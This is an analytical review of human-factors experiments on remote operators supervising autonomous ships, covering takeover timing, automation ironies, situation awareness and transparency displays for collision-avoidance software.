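Every participant in the experiment faced a handover first and then a takeover, which required the operator to detect the problem. This fixed order makes a direct comparison of the two events misleading. By the time of the takeover, participants had already had one chance to rescue a ferry and knew that the software could run into problems, so they might do equally well in both events even if takeovers are harder.

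The warning allows a fairer comparison because the researchers assigned it at random. Cheng and colleagues describe it as a notice to take over, shown on the operator's screen when the ferry met more than one boat. The warning made the event resemble a handover, whereas operators without it had to find the danger alone. Among the participants who had 20 seconds, one of the eight who got the warning was late, compared with five of the eight who did not.

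In the experiment, however, the warning always appeared when it was supposed to. If real software detected only 80 per cent of dangers, and operators were late as often as in the experiment (1 time in 16 with a warning and 5 in 16 without), they would be late in about 11 per cent of dangerous events. More than half of those late takeovers would come from the 20 per cent of dangers that the software missed. The real rate may be higher, because operators who are used to a dependable warning may stop looking for danger themselves. The Trondheim participants who had no warning had less reason to do so.

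Cheng and colleagues also made sure that participants could see and hear the request, and required them to keep monitoring the screens. These conditions are sensible in an experiment about reaction to danger, but they exclude two ways in which supervision fails: an operator can miss an alarm while busy with something else, as one of MUNIN's operators did, or respond late because they are in another room.

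### Three ferries instead of one

A participant supervising one ferry could stay in its main view, but a participant supervising three had to notice which ferry was in danger and switch to it before doing anything else. In Man and Persson's study of Nordic ferries, participants likewise expected constant switching between vessels to be demanding and found watching many screens tiring.

The participants with three ferries also had more traffic to watch, with 15 boats compared with fewer than ten for those with one ferry. The extra boats may explain some or all of the difference in late takeovers. To isolate the effect of supervising an extra ferry, researchers would have to keep the traffic the same.

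The disadvantage of supervising more ferries also seems to depend on the time available. None of the eight people who supervised three ferries and had 60 seconds was late. This is weak evidence that three ferries are manageable with a minute's notice, because it is compatible with a true rate of lateness of up to 31 per cent. But it suggests that the number of ships and the time to act have to be considered together. An operator might manage several ships on an empty ocean but only one in a harbour.

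Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, reaches a similar conclusion and argues that the number should change with traffic, weather, the technical state of the ships and the operator's expertise and workload. Porathe, who led the design of MUNIN's centre, also explains that its six ships per operator came from a timetable in which the operator would spend ten minutes on each ship every hour. This timetable keeps the operator informed about every ship, but it cannot replace an alarm. If a 15-minute encounter begins at a random point in the hour, the operator has only about a 42 per cent chance of looking at the right ship during it.

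### Navigators and gamers

The navigators and gamers performed about equally well. With 16 people in each group, the result is compatible with an advantage of roughly 0.7 standard deviations for either group, large enough to matter in hiring. An earlier version of the study by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported an advantage for gamers when skill was considered in combination with the number of ferries and decision support. The summary of the published paper omits this and concludes that neither group excelled. This caution was reasonable, because combining factors divides the 32 people into groups of eight or fewer.

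The task probably suited gamers unusually well. *Developing a video game for research and prototyping of unmanned maritime vessels*, a 2022 master's thesis, describes what appears to be the same simulator. It reports that game design principles helped participants immerse themselves in the role of operator, but warns that a focus on the game can make a simulator less realistic. Participants steered a small ferry with a joystick, in a canal without waves, and had a minute at most, so navigators could make little use of their ship sense or their experience of how a large ship responds. The result suggests that a licence is not essential for rescuing a small ferry in a simulator, but it is weak evidence about who should supervise a 200-metre bulk carrier.

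### The ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", which have become the standard argument against relying on a person as the backup for a machine. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the ones that were too difficult. The automation also takes over the everyday work on which people used to practise, so their skills fade. They must also watch for rare failures, which people do badly. As the automation becomes more reliable, its supervisor is less practised and less attentive when a failure happens, and that failure is likely to be harder to handle.

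Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects remote operation centres to suffer from this, and adds the problem of automation surprise, when a system does something its operators did not foresee. The paper's example is the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. That morning, the engines had set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. In the afternoon, as the ship rolled in heavy seas, the automation shut the engines down to protect them, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of the rocks before the crew could restart the engines. Sheltered water had been about half an hour away. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown and risk the engines. The paper relied on an interim accident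 report, so this is more an argument about design than a finding about the cause. The example also concerns a ship with engineers on board, who could restart the engines by hand.

Automation can still make ships safer overall despite the ironies. If a better system needs help a tenth as often, and its out-of-practice operators fail twice as often when they have to step in, the number of failures still falls by 80 per cent. But the ironies do undermine a safety case that relies on the operator to perform as well as an officer who has been steering all day.

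The Trondheim scenario closely fits the part of the argument about hard cases. The software handled the single boats but left the operator to deal with the pair, after it had made the situation worse by stopping. But every participant was a supervisor, with no comparison group steering the ferry by hand from the start, so the experiment cannot show how many of the late takeovers were due to supervising and how many to the difficulty of avoiding two boats in 20 seconds.

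The experiment provides almost no evidence about fading skills, because skills fade over months or years and these participants had just finished training on the simulator. Navigators and gamers performed equally, which might suggest that years of practice at sea matter less than the argument assumes, but only for a task that made little use of that practice.

The experiment compared 5 and 30 minutes of monitoring to test the effect of reduced attention, because earlier studies suggested that people stay vigilant for about 5 minutes and have probably lost their vigilance after 20 to 30. Veitch and colleagues found that the longer wait affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Cheng and colleagues found no clear effect on takeover time. They found statistical links between monitoring time and the distances to the boats, and suggest that boredom reduces awareness, but their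 figures for the manoeuvre after the takeover do not support this. Among participants given 20 seconds, none of those who had monitored for 5 minutes kept both boats at a safe distance, while half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes did. Among those given 60 seconds, the shares were 25 and 33 per cent. If anything, participants who had monitored for longer did better, though with groups this small the difference is most likely due to chance.

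Half an hour is also far shorter than a watch at sea, which commonly lasts four hours. The participants knew they were in an experiment, so they had reason to expect something to happen. An operator ashore may not. In a 2021 conference paper excerpted in the shipping magazine Hansa, Porathe imagines people monitoring well-functioning ships "week after week", and considers boredom a greater risk than overload. The experiment gives some evidence that 30 dull minutes do not ruin an operator's response, provided the operator keeps looking at the screens. It did not test whether operators would keep looking on the hundredth uneventful night, which is the more important question for the ironies.

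### What people stop noticing under autopilot

The Trondheim experiment measured what people did, which only indirectly shows what they knew. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues measured situation awareness directly, using a ship simulator in Berlin, in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023). Their 16 participants were students without a boating licence, half of them Chinese and half European. Each took a simulated 75-metre cargo ship along two routes in a Danish fjord, steering by hand on one and using an autopilot on the other.

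Half of the participants also had a heavier workload, with more sounds to respond to and some harder tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number and repeating it a minute later. Three times on each route, the researchers froze the simulator without warning, hid the screen and asked questions about the situation. Two questions were about what participants had perceived, such as how many vessels were close by. Two were about comprehension, such as the ship's present position, and two were about what came next, namely the distance to the next waypoint and the change of course there.

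Automation and a heavy workload each reduced situation awareness (p = 0.0008 and p = 0.019). The two effects added up, and awareness was lowest in busy participants on autopilot. Automation did not compensate for a heavy workload by freeing attention. Müller-Plath and colleagues note that the overall effect of automation was not very large, despite the small p-value.

Automation had its strongest effect on questions about what would happen next. It did not significantly affect perception or comprehension overall, although participants using autopilot were worse at one perception question, which asked how many vessels were nearby. They were slightly better at a control question about buildings on the shore. They seem to have looked around as much as before, but at things that mattered less for navigation.

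However, the questions about the future were a narrow test of foresight, because participants could read both answers from the electronic chart. Someone steering by hand needs to know the next change of course, while someone on autopilot can ignore it. The result may therefore show that people stop reading information they do not need, rather than that they lose the ability to think ahead. That would still be a problem for a supervisor, who has to check the next turn.

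Both studies used small samples, and the students in Berlin had a view from a bridge and an autopilot that followed a route but did not avoid collisions. Still, the two studies' results are compatible. Supervisors can lose track of what comes next within half an hour. Most can recover enough to take control if they have a minute when danger appears, but many cannot if they have only 20 seconds.

### How long it takes to get back into the loop

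In the *Hansa* article, Porathe asks whether an operator should be able to take over in "six seconds or six minutes". Engineers would like the shorter time, so that a person can solve the problems their software cannot. Human factors specialists point out that the operator may be tired or busy with something else. In the 2023 paper, Porathe suggests that seconds may be enough for a bridge officer who has been following events, but that an operator who has been dealing with another ship will more likely need minutes.

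Porathe proposes planning for this with "operator readiness levels", each with a maximum response time. A centre would schedule its operators for different levels during the day, mixing ocean passages, where they watch several ships, with narrow waters, where they watch fewer. The software on each ship would use its operator's current level to determine how early to request help. This works for predictable difficulties, such as a busy strait. It would not have helped with the second boat in Trondheim, when everyone had the same short notice.

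The ship also needs a plan for when nobody answers, because the operator may be occupied or the link may fail. Porathe therefore thinks the software should always be ready to act alone and should never simply hand the ship to an unprepared person. Stopping is not always a safe fallback, as the ferry showed when it stopped in front of the second boat.

### Porathe's display for an operator who has lost track

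In a 2022 paper, Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop display", a screen for operators who are called by an alarm and don't know what is going on. It always shows information in the same places, so that operators can learn where to look. Its border colour indicates urgency: yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.

An icon at the top left shows the type of problem, for example a mechanical failure or a navigational hazard. If another vessel is coming too close, the icon shows that vessel's type and size and the angle from which someone on board would see it. The time remaining until the software acts appears next, both as a number counting down and as a shrinking shape. A weather symbol then shows the wind, the current and the visibility, which matters because different rules apply when ships cannot see each other.

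Below this is a short text in three parts. In Porathe's example, the first part states that a vessel approaching from the port side should give way and has not done so. The second gives the relevant rule of the COLREGs, under which own ship should hold its course but may act once the other vessel is clearly not giving way. The third states what the software will do and that it will act in 36 seconds. The operator can also order the manoeuvre at once. A chart or camera view accompanies the text, turned so that the ship's heading points up and a stressed operator does not have to rotate the picture mentally.

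The 2023 version gives the operator more ways to disagree with the software. It would show alternative manoeuvres for own ship, which the operator could choose with a click, and possible manoeuvres of the other vessel as dashed lines. If the other vessel announced its intentions by radio, the operator could click on the matching line to correct the software's assumption. Full manual control would be the last resort. Porathe doubts that operators who have long been out of practice could use it safely, and suggests that they set a heading and speed or drag points on the planned route instead. These controls would address the irony of fading skills by requiring less skill.

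Porathe suggests keeping a copy of the ship's software in the centre in case the connection to the ship is lost. The copy would continue to show what the ship was probably doing, with a simulated view based on position data from shore stations. The operator would then have some idea of the situation when the link returned, although the simulation would gradually become less accurate.

The design supplies much of what the Berlin participants lacked, since it shows the operator what the software will do next and when. Better graphics would not fix its two weaknesses. First, as Porathe acknowledges, the display appears only if the software detects that it has a problem, and is only as good as the software's assessment of that problem. Second, the countdown may leave an operator who has read the icon, the weather, the rule and the plan little time to judge whether the plan is right. The 36 seconds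 in the example fall between the two times in Trondheim, and are much shorter than the minutes that Porathe thinks an operator with several ships would need.

Porathe presented the display in 2022 as a first sketch to be tested and improved later. The 2023 paper still presents it as a sketch and reports no test. The Trondheim simulator would be well suited to testing it. Researchers could replace the simple warning with the full display, keep the same 20- and 60-second intervals, and see whether operators take control sooner or spend the time reading.

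## What the supervisor needs to see: an experiment with 34 navigators

Porathe proposed a display to show operators after an alarm. Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical standards for ships and certifies them, studied more broadly what anyone supervising collision-avoidance software needs to see. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes the work of officers on the bridge, then a display based on the information they need, and finally an experiment with 34 navigators.

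Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) explain in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that researchers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. One is "seeing through" the automation. An operator who steers a distant robot with rich feedback and no noticeable delay can forget that they are working through a machine. NTNU's Prometheus cockpit, with its panorama and directional sound, is meant to create a similar effect. The other sense is "seeing into" the automation, where the display makes the software more noticeable so that the operator can check it. Van de Merwe's research concerns this second sense, which is also how the rest of this account uses the term.

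### From an officer's decisions to a supervisor's questions

Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and studied the COLREGs. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (Van de Merwe, 2023) also lists other sources, including written procedures and case studies, and workshops with experts to check the results.

The method, goal-directed task analysis, starts from a person's goal instead of the instruments in front of them. The analyst breaks the goal into the decisions it requires, then identifies the tasks and information each decision depends on. In the crossing encounter, the goal is to pass the other vessel safely. An officer must first decide whether there is a risk of collision, which requires the other vessel's bearing, distance, course and speed, and from these the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time to it (TCPA). Deciding who gives way requires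 the angle of approach, the type of vessel and the visibility. To choose a manoeuvre, the officer also needs to know the water depth, the other traffic and how quickly their own ship turns.

Van de Merwe went through these steps for conventional navigation and again for supervision. A supervisor needs most of the information the officer needs, and also has to know how the software made each decision. Suppose the supervisor knows that the CPA is 0.36 miles, but not that the engineers set the software to accept any distance above 0.3 miles. The supervisor may then wait for a turn that the software won't make.

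A drawback of starting from bridge work is that officers may not notice or mention that they use information that reaches them without effort, such as the motion of the ship. Watching officers at work, as van de Merwe did, reduces this problem but probably does not remove it. The MUNIN participants realised how much they relied on motion and engine noise only when they sat in a room without either.

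The analysis also produces a list without priorities. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that the list specifies what information to make available, but not how much to show at once or when. Showing everything would probably overload the supervisor, while showing a few isolated items would not give a full picture of the software's reasoning. The researchers therefore needed a way to divide the list into parts.

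### The stages of processing and their layers

They took the division from a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. Engineers normally use the model to decide which parts of a job to automate. Van de Merwe uses it to decide which information the software should disclose to its supervisor. In the version for ships, the stages are close to the four in the first section's account of collision-avoidance software:

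- **Condition detection** produces a list of the objects around the ship.
- **Condition analysis** turns the list into a picture of the risks.
- **Action planning** produces a planned manoeuvre.
- **Action control** carries the manoeuvre out.

Van de Merwe and colleagues designed a transparency layer for each of the first three stages. They gave action control no layer of its own because, in their view, the software only executes a decision at that stage and processes no information.

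The software works from detection to planning, but the designers added these layers to the display in the opposite order. They reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and then why it chose this manoeuvre. The minimum display therefore shows the plan. A fuller display adds the analysis behind the plan, and the fullest adds what the software has detected.

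In the example, a radar screen shows own ship meeting another vessel head-on. The plan layer draws own ship's track for the next 18 minutes in three six-minute steps. The letters "GW" beside own ship mean that its plan is to give way, and a side panel shows its present and next course and speed. From this the supervisor can tell that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. Under the COLREGs, a change of course should be large enough for the other vessel to notice readily, so some navigators might find 12 degrees too little. They could raise that objection from the plan layer alone.

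The analysis layer colours the vessel on a collision course red. It colours a second vessel orange if the software has to take it into account when turning. Short labels give the type of encounter and vessel. A ring around own ship marks the directions in which it can manoeuvre during the next six minutes, and tables list details of the other vessels and the factors the software used to determine a safe speed. The detection layer puts a green circle and an identifier on every object the software has found, gives an initial classification of each, and reports the state of the sensors.

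### The crossing encounter, layer by layer

The same layers apply to the crossing encounter, in which own ship steers north at 12 knots and the other vessel approaches from the north-east. Suppose the software has chosen the 30-degree turn to starboard. Each six-minute step of the track is 1.2 miles long. The ships will be closest after 12 minutes, so the drawn track covers the whole manoeuvre.

| Stage | What the display would show | A fault the operator could find there |
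|---|---|---|
| Action planning | "Give way", a turn from 000° to 030° at 12 knots, and the track for the next 18 minutes | A turn of only 10°, or a turn to port |
| Condition analysis | The other vessel in red, labelled as a crossing motor vessel, with a CPA of 0.36 miles and a TCPA of 15 minutes if own ship does nothing | A third vessel near the planned track that the software has left out of account |
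| Condition detection | A marker on every vessel found, its likely type, and the state of the radar and other sensors | A small boat without a marker, or a sensor that has failed |
| Action control (no layer) | Possibly the actual heading beside the planned one | A rudder that does not respond |

If a vessel were anchored one mile away in the direction of the planned turn, the software could no longer turn the ship 30 degrees. It would slow to 6 knots instead, giving a CPA of 0.97 miles. An operator with only the plan layer would see the ship slow down where most navigators would expect a turn, and might wonder whether something was wrong. With the analysis layer, the operator would also see a gap at 030° in the ring around own ship, which would explain why the software didn't turn the ship.

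The proposed order adds the detection layer last, but only that layer could reveal that the software has missed an object. If the software misses a small fishing boat, the plan layer shows a normal track and the analysis layer shows a normal risk picture. Even with the detection layer, the operator has to notice that a marker is missing, which is possible only if another source, such as the raw radar picture or a camera, shows the boat.

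Wrong data are harder still to find. If the software measures the other vessel's speed as 10 knots when it is really 12, as in the first section's example, all the layers will agree because they depend on the same wrong speed. The operator's best clue would be the bearing, which would stay at 045° when the software's figures imply that it should move to between 047° and 048° in five minutes. Few people would notice so small a difference unless they were looking for it. This kind of transparency helps an operator find mistakes in the software's reasoning more than mistakes in its data.

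Other designers have since used the same approach. Jose and colleagues drew on these layers for their interface and added comparisons between manoeuvres to the planning stage. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes layers that nautical students and licensed navigators tried in a simulator.

### Building the traffic

To test the displays, van de Merwe and colleagues needed realistic traffic, varied enough that participants would not learn the answers. A navigator with a naval certificate and five years' experience created 70 situations in a desktop simulator. In some, own ship met another vessel head-on, crossed its path, overtook it or was overtaken by it, and in others there was no risk of collision. The situations also varied in whether own ship had to give way, how much other traffic there was, whether land was close, and whether the other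 vessel was limited in its ability to manoeuvre, for instance because it was refuelling.

They defined complexity by how much room own ship had to manoeuvre. It could turn in any direction in low-complexity situations, but in high-complexity ones obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres, as the anchored vessel does in the example above.

Two other navigators spent a day and a half checking the situations. For each one, they said whether there was a risk of collision, what type of encounter it was and what own ship should do, and they rated its realism, complexity and likelihood. In a second workshop, another two navigators thought aloud as they looked at five situations with the transparency layers. The researchers wanted to know how these navigators thought the software would solve the problem, rather than how they would solve it themselves. This distinction matters in any test of transparency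 because an experienced navigator can often guess the right manoeuvre from the COLREGs without reading the display, so a correct answer may reflect the navigator's own knowledge more than what the layers showed.

The designers kept the situations manageable by leaving out bad weather, technical failures and conflicts with more than one vessel at a time. Own ship therefore never had to give way to one ship while holding its course for another, and high complexity in these situations means a lack of space rather than conflicting duties toward several vessels. In Trondheim, by contrast, the ferry got into trouble because of a second boat.

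### What the 34 navigators understood

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision and grounding avoidance system displayed in 16 traffic situations. The experiment had two levels of complexity and four of transparency. That makes eight combinations, so 16 situations allow two for each.

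The four levels of transparency differed in the amount and type of information they gave about the software's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Decisions and planned actions belong to the plan layer, reasoning to the analysis layer, and input data to the detection layer.

The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and how long the navigators took to understand the system's decisions and planned actions. They examined situation awareness overall and at each of Endsley's three levels (perception, comprehension and projection) to see whether the displays affected comprehension differently from the other two.

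| Outcome | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | Worsened, but transparency cancelled the effect on comprehension |
| Mental workload | Did not increase | Increased |
| Time to comprehend decisions and plans | Increased when the display showed the software's reasoning | Increased |

The improvement in situation awareness is the main result in favour of the layers, but part of it may only show that navigators can read the display. If a display shows which vessel the software treats as the greatest risk, people who see it will be better at answering a question about which vessel that is. This is still useful to know, because people can miss information on a crowded screen and a supervisor needs to know how the software assesses the traffic. But better answers to such a question do not show that the navigators understood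 the traffic itself any better.

The result for comprehension in complex traffic is harder to dismiss this way. Complex situations generally worsened situation awareness whatever the display showed. At Endsley's second level, however, greater transparency made up for the difficulty, and navigators still understood the software's reasoning. The reason for a manoeuvre is least obvious in this kind of traffic. In open water, a navigator can usually work out why a ship turns to starboard for a vessel crossing from that side. When the ship slows down instead because an anchored vessel blocks the turn, the explanation depends on what the software has taken into account.

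The study detected no effect of transparency on workload, but it was small and may have missed a real one. Even if each navigator had worked with every level of transparency, which makes the best use of a small group, 34 people would give only about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. A smaller rise in workload could easily have gone undetected. The study did find that complex traffic increased workload, so its measure could detect a change. Any extra effort the layers demanded was therefore probably modest, but the result doesn't show that they demanded none.

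### The price in time

Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic slowed them down too, at every level of transparency.

People took longer to understand a plan when the display gave the reasons for it, most likely because they read the reasons. Someone who sees only a 30-degree turn can quickly say what the ship is going to do, while someone who also sees coloured vessels, labels, a ring of possible directions and a table of figures will check how these fit together before answering. The quicker answers may reflect a poorer understanding, since the displays that slowed the navigators down also improved their situation awareness.

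How much the delay matters depends on its length and on the time available. If the reasoning adds ten seconds, that would take about one per cent of the operator's 15 minutes in the crossing encounter, but half the time of the Trondheim participants who had 20 seconds. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful about extending the principle to time-critical applications.

Porathe's display, with its 36-second countdown, would be one of these. The 34 navigators' results suggest that the reasons it gives would slow the operator down, though they might also help the operator understand the plan better. Whether the better understanding is worth the delay probably depends on what the operator can still do in the seconds left.

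A display might need to keep the plan and some simple detection information, such as a marker on each vessel, permanently in view, and let the operator open the tables of figures when there is time. Showing only the plan by default would suit the order in which van de Merwe and colleagues add their layers, but people look for reasons mainly when a plan surprises them. An operator who finds a plan plausible has no reason to open the detection layer, and a plan can look plausible even when it ignores an undetected boat. A marker probably takes little time to read, but the experiment did not set out to find the best mix of permanent and optional information.

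### What 17 earlier studies found

Before designing the experiment, van de Merwe looked for evidence from other industries. The 2022 review began with a search of three databases that returned 1,714 articles, including duplicates. Van de Merwe read 59 in full, and the co-authors independently checked 25 of them. Seventeen studies met the criteria, which required each study to compare people working with more and less transparent automation in a safety-critical setting.

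Nine of the studies were military, mostly about drones and support for ground troops. There were two each on cars, civil defence and civil aviation, and one each on nuclear power and robotics. None was about ships. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted them by what the participants had to do, because the usefulness of information depends on the task.

| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
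|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | Only one study measured it, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better choices, with mixed effects on response time |
| Supervise and intervene when necessary | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged | Mostly better |
| Monitor only | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Very little evidence |

The most useful results for remote operators come from the studies in which people responded to the automation's proposals. In three of them, participants with more transparent displays were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, while a fourth found no difference. How well people did this is close to a direct measure of calibrated trust. It tells us more than asking whether people understand the automation, because a person can understand a bad plan and still approve it.

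The results of the 2024 experiment are consistent with the review on the main points. Of the nine studies in the review that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and the rest found no effect. Only two of the 17 studies found an increase in workload. In one of these, the researchers attributed the increase to the extra text participants had to read, which suggests that designers should use symbols where they can. Van de Merwe's display uses symbols for much of its information, though it also has tables.

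The results for time are less consistent. Among the studies of proposals, one found that transparency made people slower, two found that it made them faster, and one found no difference. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. In some of the earlier studies, participants had to check a proposal against set criteria, such as how long a drone would take to reach an area. A display that supplies the relevant figures can save them work. The 34 navigators had to interpret what the system was doing, and each added layer gave them more to interpret. An operator at a remote operation centre has to do both, so transparency could make them faster in some encounters and slower in others.

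The result can also depend on how awareness is measured. In SAGAT, researchers interrupt the task to ask factual questions, much as those in Berlin did. In SART, people rate their own awareness. One study in the review used both methods on the same task, and only the factual questions showed that transparency helped. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. This matters for any trial of a new display, because operators can feel well informed when they are not.

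The experiment improves on most of this earlier work by testing navigators on navigation. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, typically students or members of the public, and only four used experts, even counting ordinary car drivers. Results from students leave readers to guess how much a display would help professionals. Students may gain more than professionals, who already know much of what the display shows, or they may gain less because they don't know what to do with the information.

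The review's favourable conclusion is fairly tentative. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and some reported so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results into an overall estimate. They could compare only the directions of the effects, which gives a small study with a chance result the same weight as a large and careful one. They also included only peer-reviewed publications. If researchers are less likely to publish studies in which transparency made no difference, the published record will look more favourable than it should.

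All 17 studies also made displays more transparent by adding to the information already shown, so it is difficult to tell which type of information helped. If a display with the plan, the analysis and the detected objects works better than one with the plan alone, the benefit might come from the analysis, the detected objects or the combination. The distinction matters to a designer with limited screen space. The review therefore recommends research into which types of information are valuable. The experiment's finding that reasoning in particular slowed people down is a small part of the answer.

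The least encouraging evidence in the review comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, a study of licensed operators in a nuclear control room. Transparency helped when the automation ran individual components, but not when it ran whole procedures, which is closer to what a self-steering ship does.

### Interpreting a picture and keeping a watch

The navigators in the experiment interpreted situations on a display but did not supervise a ship through a long watch, which limits what the results can show.

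The most obvious difference between the experiment and real supervision is attention. A participant looks at the screen because a researcher has just presented something on it, while a remote operator may have stopped looking after hours of uneventful traffic. The layers can provide a lot of information, but only to an operator who is looking. The Berlin participants on autopilot tended to miss the next change of course. A planned track would make it more prominent, but an operator could also grow used to the track and stop checking it.

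A real encounter also changes over time. Over 15 minutes, the other vessel may slow down or turn, a third may come into range, and the software may revise its plan many times. The operator has to notice what has changed on the display and decide whether it matters. An officer or operator who follows the encounter from the beginning has time to absorb each new piece of information as it arrives. The layers might be easier to use then than in the experiment, where participants had to make sense of a whole situation at once.

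However, the experiment may be realistic for an operator who supervises several ships. When an alarm makes the operator switch from one ship to another, they meet an unfamiliar traffic situation and have to work out quickly what the software is doing, much as the 34 navigators did 16 times. The results are therefore probably most relevant to the first minute or so after a switch, when it is valuable to understand the software's reasoning but there is little time to read about it.

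Even then, an operator who understands the situation must still choose whether to let the ship carry on or take control. The operator may hesitate to overrule software that has been right many times, or may approve a plan because the display presents it neatly. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the results concern the understanding that should come before this choice. The three studies in the review that counted correct acceptances and rejections give some reason to expect better choices as well, but their participants were not supervising ships.

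A fuller test would have navigators supervise for several hours, with long quiet periods and a few encounters at unpredictable times. In some encounters the software should make different kinds of error, such as choosing too small a turn, missing a vessel or measuring a speed incorrectly. Researchers could then see which layer, if any, helped people find each fault, how long they took, and how often they interrupted a safe manoeuvre. Such a test would be expensive. With four levels of transparency and only a few faults per watch, it would also need far more than 34 navigators to detect differences between the displays.

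## Displays tested in a ship simulator

The 34 navigators interpreted traffic on a screen but did not steer a ship. Andreas Nygard Madsen, a deck officer and associate professor at NTNU, tested displays in ship simulators instead. In the 2023 study, participants saw only the route the software proposed. In the 2025 study, they also saw information about the software's reasoning.

### A route without reasons

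In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) asked seven final-year deck officer students to imagine they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operation centre. Each student had at least two years' experience at sea. They knew each ship's position but not what was happening around it. When one ship raised a red flag, the participant went to a simulated bridge with a 120-degree view, radar, ship controls and two ECDIS screens.

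A dotted red line on one of the screens showed the route the software proposed. The participant had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre, and the ship would follow the line unless the participant chose something else. The researchers called this "minimal explainability". They wanted to find out whether participants could understand the reason for the route from the traffic alone.

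The participants did not know that an experienced navigator had drawn all the routes in advance. In four of the eight scenarios, the route was deliberately worse than it could have been, but it would not have caused a collision. The scenarios came from documented traffic in a fjord in western Norway, where the ship had to cross a ferry route.

Afterwards, the participants answered questions by marking a point on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

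| Question | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate was the system? | 60 | 20–88 |
| How reliable was it? | 61 | 19–98 |
| How trustworthy was it? | 58 | 32–71 |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44 | 16–75 |
| How easy was it to understand how it reached its suggestions? | 59 | 21–78 |
| How well did you understand how it builds its situation awareness? | 40 | 11–69 |
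| How important is it to understand its reasoning? | 87 | 65–100 |

Madsen and colleagues say participants were much less comfortable relying on the system for critical decisions than their other ratings might suggest. But only four of the seven scored this lower than trustworthiness, and the average drop of about 15 points could be due to chance (95 per cent interval −3 to 32).

The ratings also do not show whether participants relied on the system at the right times. Only two said that no suggestion was misleading, so most had noticed a problem. (The reported answers to this question add up to eight, but there were only seven participants.) The researchers do not report how often participants rejected the four weaker routes, which would have tested calibrated trust more directly.

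### What the line left out

Five participants said the suggestions were much harder to understand when the system had to account for more than one ship. Almost all of them mentioned the same scenario, in which two ships approached from starboard. The system proposed that own ship pass behind the first and then turn to port to leave more room for the second, but the line seemed to take own ship to port and ahead of both. The participants were therefore objecting to a manoeuvre the system had not proposed, although there was a better solution than the one it did propose.

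A line on a chart shows where own ship will go, but not where other ships will be when it gets there, which can mislead people even in a simple encounter. In the first section's crossing encounter, a 30-degree turn to starboard would appear as a line passing 1.2 miles in front of the other vessel's bow. Own ship would need 16 minutes to reach that point, and by then the other vessel would have crossed the line and be 1.5 miles to the west. Own ship would therefore pass behind the other vessel, although the line appears to cross ahead of it.

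All seven participants asked for a way to fast-forward the situation and see how the manoeuvre would turn out. One proposal was to show two animations side by side, one with the suggested manoeuvre and one with no action. Four participants wanted to know which COLREGs the system had applied and why it considered the manoeuvre correct. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority. All seven also thought the system should show how it builds its situation awareness.

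At 30 times normal speed, an animation of a 15-minute encounter takes 30 seconds to watch, half the minimum time these participants had. Operators may also need time to stop what they are doing. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. An operator who took that long and then watched the animation would have three of the minimum 60 seconds left. Watching the animation could be part of the recovery, but the display would have to start it automatically.

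Despite their criticisms, the participants gave the experience an average score of 74, and all of them thought such a system would be helpful. One said that even a poor suggestion was "really helpful as a starting point". This is encouraging for a system that advises an officer who is already navigating, but less so for remote supervision, where the ship carries out the suggestion unless the operator stops it.

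### Colours for safe and unsafe headings

Other researchers had already proposed ways to show more than a route, but a systematic search for peer-reviewed research published between January 2012 and September 2023 found only 22 relevant publications. Thirteen addressed strategies, such as risk management and design principles, eight addressed visualisation, and four addressed technology, such as ways for ships to exchange their planned routes. Some covered more than one subject. None measured how its proposals affected operators' situation awareness.

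Colour coding is one of the main visual techniques. Zhang and colleagues describe a radar or chart overlay that uses CPA and TCPA to rate danger in five colours, from no hazard to extreme danger. Another design uses a rosette of coloured sectors for the same purpose as the ring in van de Merwe's analysis layer.

The crossing encounter shows how such a ring could work. Suppose it marks headings red if the CPA would be less than half a mile, yellow if it would be between half a mile and one mile, and green if it would be more. If own ship stays at 12 knots and the other vessel holds its course and speed, the ring would look like this:

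| Own ship's heading | CPA (nautical miles) | Colour | Which vessel passes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330° to 344° | 1.6 to 1.0 | Green | Own ship |
| 345° to 356° | 1.0 to 0.5 | Yellow | Own ship |
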